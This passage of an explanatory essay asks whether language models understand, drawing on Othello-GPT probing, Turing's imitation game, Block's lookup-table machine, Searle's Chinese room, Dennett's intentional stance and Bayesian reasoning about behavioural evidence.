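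Editing can also reveal why a network makes a particular move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues flipped each square of the internal board in turn and recorded how much the probability of the chosen move fell. For the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. For a network trained on expert games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play. Both networks might produce the same legal move in the same position, and someone who saw only that move couldn't tell which had learned strategy.

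The same approach could help with the car wash question. When a model recommends walking and never mentions that the car has to be there, we can't tell from its written working whether it failed to retrieve this fact or retrieved it without acting on it. Researchers could train a probe on other errands to detect whether an object has to be at the destination, check that it works on new errands, and then apply it to the failed answers. If the probe detected the requirement there, they could strengthen that signal and see whether the answer changed from "walk" to "drive", using trips to a coffee shop as a control. If it detected the requirement only when a better prompt produced the right answer, a retrieval failure would be much more likely. Only Anthropic could run this experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but anyone with enough computing power could try it on the seven downloadable models that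 Li, Zhang and colleagues tested.

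## Could behaviour alone ever establish understanding?

Most people decide whether a chatbot understands by talking to it, rather than by examining its activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines in much the same way. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game.

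In Turing's original game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version people now call the Turing test, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. People sometimes quote this forecast as if it were a pass mark.

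Turing thought that passing would mean much more than failing. A man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and a thinking machine might be just as bad at passing for a man. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, a player takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but he says later that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes, so the wrong answer may not mean that the player can't add correctly.

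Turing also compared the imitation game to a viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks why a sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day, and the student replies that "spring" wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "winter" would, and the student answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the student replies that the phrase means a typical one. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student who had only memorised an essay on the sonnet would soon have no prepared answer to give.

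### Aunt Bertha's replies

The best-known argument that no conversation could be enough comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first repairs a weakness in the Turing test, whose result depends on the judge. Some judges might be too easily convinced. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock reply, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Other judges might be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because of its odd style.

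Block therefore drops the judge and considers the claim that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, and the same argument applies to understanding. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine could have this capacity by looking up every reply in a list.
2. That machine would have no intelligence.
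3. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence.

A large team of programmers builds the machine by writing down every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep that side consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. Block says that such a machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since a programmer thought of any clever pun it makes.

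Most people accept the second premise when they hear how the machine works, but a committed behaviourist could reject it. Block defends it with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Nobody who discovers the trick still thinks Jones is a genius, even though his moves are just as good. So we already accept that learning how someone produced a performance can change what it shows about them.

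Block adds that the machine would be equally unintelligent if its list had arisen by cosmic accident rather than by copying, because looking things up is such a simple process. But he doesn't require machines to think as people do. He imagines Martians whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours, and says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent.

### More entries than atoms

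Suppose that a language model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and that a conversation lasts 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The number of possible conversations is

$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100} \times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom could store one entry, the table would need all of them to cover conversations of 17 tokens, or about a dozen words.

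Most of those sequences are gibberish, and there are ways to save space. Block describes a version of the machine that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, arranged as a branching tree. If the interrogator contributes half of the tokens, the tree needs about $10^{235}$ entries. He also suggests holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. If the interrogator types just 40 words, there are still about $10^{117}$ possible sequences.

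Block had anticipated this objection, and himself estimated that an hour of conversation would require $10^{1500}$ strings. He replied that the machine needed only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. He added that no known law rules out infinitely divisible matter, which would allow creatures the size of electrons to keep the records. The first reply is good, but the second doesn't help much in understanding real machines.

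Real systems are too small to store a table of replies like the one in Block's machine. If each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters stores 16 bits, the network holds 2.8 trillion bits, but there are 125 trillion possible three-token prompts, so it couldn't store even a yes-or-no answer for each. GPT-3 has to compute its replies to most of the prompts it could receive, and so does any other system that people could build. Sensible replies to a wide enough range of questions are therefore evidence about what happens inside a system, because they rule out the lookup table that made Block's machine unintelligent.

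This argument has a gap, because nobody types most of those prompts. A machine could store replies to common questions and handle the rest with tricks like ELIZA's. Block thought such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored in a long test, misread questions and ramble. New and unexpected questions are the obvious way to expose it, since nobody could have stored the answers. This is the best justification for adversarial questioning, though the questioner has to count the successes as well as the failures.

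### Computing the right words in the wrong way

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had made a similar point to Block at a conference in 1978. One could define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the resources needed, and the table would then not qualify. Block answered that anyone who defines it this way has conceded his main point, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the machine.

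He also thought the condition was badly formulated. Some version of his machine might meet it if a system only has to *postpone* the explosion long enough to hold a conversation. But if a system has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail the condition too, because our own minds may rely on methods that work only for fairly short problems.

Block then described machines that do compute their replies but, he argued, still don't think. One calculates the path of every particle in your body and types whatever your fingers would have typed. Another uses a theory of your psychology to predict what you would say. If someone asks who your favourite philosopher is, you consider the question and say "Heraclitus", whereas the machine calculates that you would make that noise and then produces it.

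These examples are less convincing than the table. Block says only that the machines are "arguably" unintelligent, and that he doesn't have space for a full argument. A machine that calculated every step of your thinking would need something that corresponded to each of your beliefs and changed when that belief changed. It isn't obvious what else thinking would require. In a footnote, Block accepts that some systems of this general kind are intelligent, and says that the others can be recognised because their internal states don't affect one another in the way our mental states do.

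Language models are more likely to use another wrong process, the shortcut. Showing that a model computes its answers doesn't rule out shortcuts, because a shortcut is itself a computation. But a shortcut gives wrong answers on some inputs, and a tester can look for them. No behavioural test could expose the particle simulation, because it is designed to type exactly what you would. Block's rejoinder is therefore much more serious as an objection to defining intelligence by behaviour than as a practical worry about testing a chatbot.

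### A man who can't read Chinese

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle argued that the kind of computation makes no difference to whether a program understands. He discussed a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. People say no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, and the program could give the same answer by using stored information about restaurants. Some researchers said that the program literally understood the story.

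Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with sheets of Chinese writing and English instructions for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in more sheets, and he follows the instructions and passes sheets back. He doesn't know that the sheets he receives contain stories and questions, or that the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer running those instructions as a program has nothing that he lacks, Searle argues, so it doesn't understand the stories either.

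Searle's Chinese room argument has a different target from Block's, although the room resembles Block's machine with a person inside. Searle writes that different machines can have the same inputs and outputs while working on different principles, and that this "is not the point at all". He claims that no program, whatever its principles, is enough for understanding, because a person could carry it out without understanding anything. If researchers found a detailed model of restaurants inside a language model and showed that it controlled the answers, Block could treat this as progress. Searle could reply that he would perform the same steps with pencil and paper and still not know what a hamburger was.

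Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines of a sort. He believes that brains produce understanding through their physical and chemical properties, and he leaves open whether other materials could do the same. If he is right, neither asking more questions nor inspecting the program more closely will establish whether a machine understands.

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a part can have properties that the whole lacks. A man's heart may weigh 300 grams, for example, while he weighs far more. Searle would need a further reason to think that any understanding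 in the memorised system must be the man's. He partly answers this by objecting that nobody would believe in a second understander without already assuming that running the right program is enough for understanding. That objection is fair, but it leaves the question open.

The example also relies on our picturing a man with a rulebook, and our intuitions about him are a poor guide to a process on the scale of a language model. GPT-3 performs about 350 billion simple operations for each token, so at one operation a second Searle would take roughly 11,000 years to produce his first token. He could stipulate that he works faster, and slowness doesn't prove that anything understands.

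### Beliefs as a way of predicting

Block and Searle both assume that all the facts about a system's behaviour still leave open whether it thinks. Dennett disagreed. His approach, the intentional stance, is to treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. People do this automatically when they play against a chess computer. They assume that it wants to win and sees that their queen is undefended, so they expect it to take the queen, even if they know nothing about its code. On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way.

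When asked about the car wash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose to drive if it had no system prompt, but usually did when it had to write down the task first. Ascribing to it the belief that the car has to be at the car wash therefore predicts its answers badly in the first case and well in the second. For someone who follows Dennett, the ascription is useful under some conditions and misleading under others, and there is no further question about what the model believed all along. On this view, looking inside the model might produce better predictions, but it wouldn't uncover a belief that existed independently of them.

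Searle thought that this sort of view attributed beliefs too readily. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs, and Searle replied that this consequence refutes any theory that implies it. A defender could answer that attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing, because a description of the switch predicts everything it will do. Nobody can make useful predictions about a chatbot by following billions of numbers, so attributing beliefs to it helps us predict its behaviour. The drawback of this answer is that whether something has beliefs now depends partly on what other ways we have of predicting it.

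Block's table is also awkward for Dennett. Anyone who ascribed Aunt Bertha's beliefs to it would predict its replies very well, so by the simplest version of his view it has those beliefs. According to Block, Dennett accepted the amended definition, which rules out exponential explosion. So even he wanted at least one condition on the internal process, though any machine that could hold a real conversation would have to meet it in practice.

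### How many failures can an ability survive?

Those who think understanding is something more than behaviour need a way to infer it from behaviour. The usual method is to ask what would best explain the system's record. Grzankowski, Keeling and two other philosophers (2025) examine this method in *Deflating Deflationism*. Two of the four work at Google, and together they defend the view that some talk of beliefs and knowledge in language models is justified.

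Their example is a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. Cheating or memorising would explain both results, while understanding arithmetic would explain only the good marks. Sceptics argue the same way when a model solves a puzzle but fails a slightly altered version, as GPT-3.5 did with Ullman's stories.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think people apply it too quickly, without first ruling out the possibility that a model has the ability and fails for another reason. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. If so, the error could come from the form of the input and doesn't show that they can't count.

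Grzankowski and colleagues also compare some failures to human lapses. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know it was Noah. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon refuses to operate on the son because "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models have given this answer even when the riddle is changed so that the mother dies instead. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question triggers a familiar answer too quickly. This is plausible, but they admit that people may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle. Figures for how often people fall for it would strengthen the comparison.

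The rival explanation is that the model has a patchwork of narrow abilities, each good for one familiar kind of question. A simple calculation shows when each explanation does better. Suppose that a tester invents ten new kinds of question that all require the same ability. A system with the general ability should manage each kind with a probability of 95%, and a patchwork should happen to cover each kind with a probability of 50%. These figures are only for illustration. If the system fails $k$ of the ten kinds, the record favours the general ability by a factor of

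$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.50}\right)^{10-k} \times \left(\frac{0.05}{0.50}\right)^{k}$$

| Kinds failed | What the record favours |
|---|---|
| 0 | General ability, by about 600 to 1 |
| 1 | General ability, by about 32 to 1 |
| 2 | General ability, by about 1.7 to 1 |
| 3 | Patchwork, by about 11 to 1 |

Each failure shifts the odds against the general explanation by a factor of 19, so it remains much more likely than the alternative after one failure, slightly more likely after two, and less likely after three. If capable people also find these questions tricky and manage each kind only 80% of the time, we should expect the same 80% from a system with the general ability. The general explanation would then still be slightly more likely after three failures. We can't say how much unevenness is too much without knowing how uneven capable people are, which is one more reason to test them.

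The pattern of failures is informative too. Suppose two models each get 180 out of 200 questions right, with 20 questions of each of ten kinds. One gets 18 right of each kind, while the other gets every question right in nine kinds and every question wrong in the tenth. Occasional slips would explain the first record but not the second, because if each question has a 10% chance of a slip, the chance of failing all 20 of one kind is one in $10^{20}$. Either the second model has a collection of separate abilities and lacks one, or it has a general ability that something specific is blocking. To find out which, the tester can remove the suspected obstacle. If a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" succeeds when the letters have spaces between them, the way it receives text was probably the problem.

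Without a check like this, a defender could invent a new obstacle for every failure, and no record would count against the ability. Millière and Buckner write that claims about what held a performance back need independent support, which researchers rarely provide even for humans. A general ability with one tested obstacle may explain the record better than a patchwork does, but if the explanation needs fifteen untested obstacles, it is hardly different from a patchwork.

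Grzankowski and colleagues raise the harder problem of deciding what the ability includes. For example, people usually feel some discomfort when they learn that one of their beliefs is wrong. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a model that lacks it has no beliefs, but if it is just a fact about people, its absence doesn't matter. Similarly, more testing won't settle whether adding in base 9 is part of understanding addition, and someone has to decide that before a failure in base 9 can count against a model.

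They also accept the common remark that a model is only predicting the next token, but argue that this is compatible with reasoning, because predicting the next token of a proof may require it. The remark also doesn't help predict which questions the model will get right. A model that can keep track of other people's beliefs should succeed on new stories, and one that matches superficial patterns should fail when small details change. Testers can check both predictions, but a model that predicts tokens could produce either result.

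### The lifelong pen-pal

Turing had another argument for judging machines by their conversation. He wrote that we could be certain another person thinks only by being that person, so we usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". It would be unfair to demand more of a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues quote a version by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had exchanged letters with a pen-pal all your life, you would be sure he had a mind without ever seeing him. If he turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to stop believing that for that reason alone.

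The obvious reply is that we know other people are built like us, so we don't judge them on behaviour alone. We credit people with minds when they are asleep, and would do the same for a paralysed person who couldn't communicate at all. Searle says that we ascribe mental states to dogs and monkeys partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and partly because they are "made of similar stuff to ourselves". The pen-pal example implicitly relies on this too, since anyone who receives letters for decades assumes that a human being is writing them.

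Grzankowski and colleagues agree that we have more to go on with a person we can see, but they doubt that skin or a circulatory system has much to do with having a mind. They may be right about skin, but other people also have the same kind of brain as we do, which developed in much the same way, and each of us knows from our own case that such a brain can come with understanding. Millière and Buckner point out that tests designed for people depend on this sort of background. Psychologists have independent reasons to think that people have a specific capacity for understanding other minds, such as how early it appears in children. That evidence supports taking a child's success on a false-belief test as a sign of the capacity, but we have no such evidence to draw on when a language model passes.

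Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a conversation is 20 times as likely if the speaker understands it as if the speaker doesn't. If we were already 99% sure that the speaker understands because the speaker is human, we become 99.95% sure. If we gave a machine only a 5% chance beforehand, the same conversation raises it to 51%. So it is reasonable to treat the two differently after identical conversations. But a second piece of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, would raise the machine to about 95%. Because a machine isn't built like us, we need more evidence from its behaviour, but that evidence still counts. Anyone who says no amount could be enough is relying on a different argument, such as Searle's.

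The strength of the evidence also depends on what the behaviour is supposed to show. Language models train on enormous numbers of sentences in which people describe their feelings, so a model would probably produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training may fully explain these reports, and they are much more cautious about consciousness than about belief. But a model can't correctly answer a problem that is solved nowhere in its training text just by imitating people who solve problems. It must also have picked up some way of solving it. The parity argument is therefore much stronger for problem-solving than for reports of experience.

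Searle answered this argument by saying that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. If understanding is more than running a program, good evidence that a machine runs the right program is not evidence that it understands.

### Definition, proof and evidence

Turing left it unclear what passing his test was meant to establish. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three readings. On the first, thinking is just behaving as if you think. On the second, passing is evidence that the machine reproduces relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the third, whether a machine thinks depends on how people react to it in the game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people also use "Turing test" for any behaviour that supposedly guarantees, as a matter of logic, the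 presence of a mind, and that many regard Block's machine as a decisive objection to the idea that behaviour could guarantee this. An objection that defeats one of these claims may not affect another.

| Claim | What Block's machine does to it | What the size of the table does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: to understand is to be able to reply sensibly to anything | Refutes it, if the machine doesn't understand | Nothing, because a definition has to cover imaginary cases |
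| Proof: every machine we could build that replies sensibly to anything must understand | Nothing, because we couldn't build it | Removes one counterexample but doesn't exclude others |
| Evidence: sensible replies to unpredictable questions make understanding more likely | Nothing | Strengthens it, by ruling out a complete table of replies |

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2008) tries to reconcile two attitudes he considers well founded. The first, held by most philosophers, is that the test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence. The second is that if a machine really passed a full version of the test, refusing to call it intelligent would be, he writes, a sign of "nothing but our orneriness". The table suggests one way to hold both attitudes, since the first concerns every machine we can imagine and the second concerns machines that somebody might actually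 build.

His title refers to a procedure in computer science in which a questioner checks a claim by asking unpredictable questions and accepts a tiny chance of being fooled. If a machine had good replies to only half of the questions a tester might ask, it would pass a test of 20 random questions about once in a million tries. Passing isn't a mathematical proof, but most people would accept those odds. As with the exams, a machine with only a few gaps could still pass, so the tester would need a longer test or a good guess about where the gaps are. Even then, the test would only show whether the machine can answer the questions. To establish that it understands them, one would also have to rule out a wrong process that never shows in the answers.

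Very few people in these disputes deny that behaviour is evidence. Searle says that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide enough range, we would find it "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with mental states, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He would stop crediting it with them if he learned that it was running a program. Turing expected the machine in his game to be a digital computer, so learning that it ran a program would have given him no reason to change his mind.
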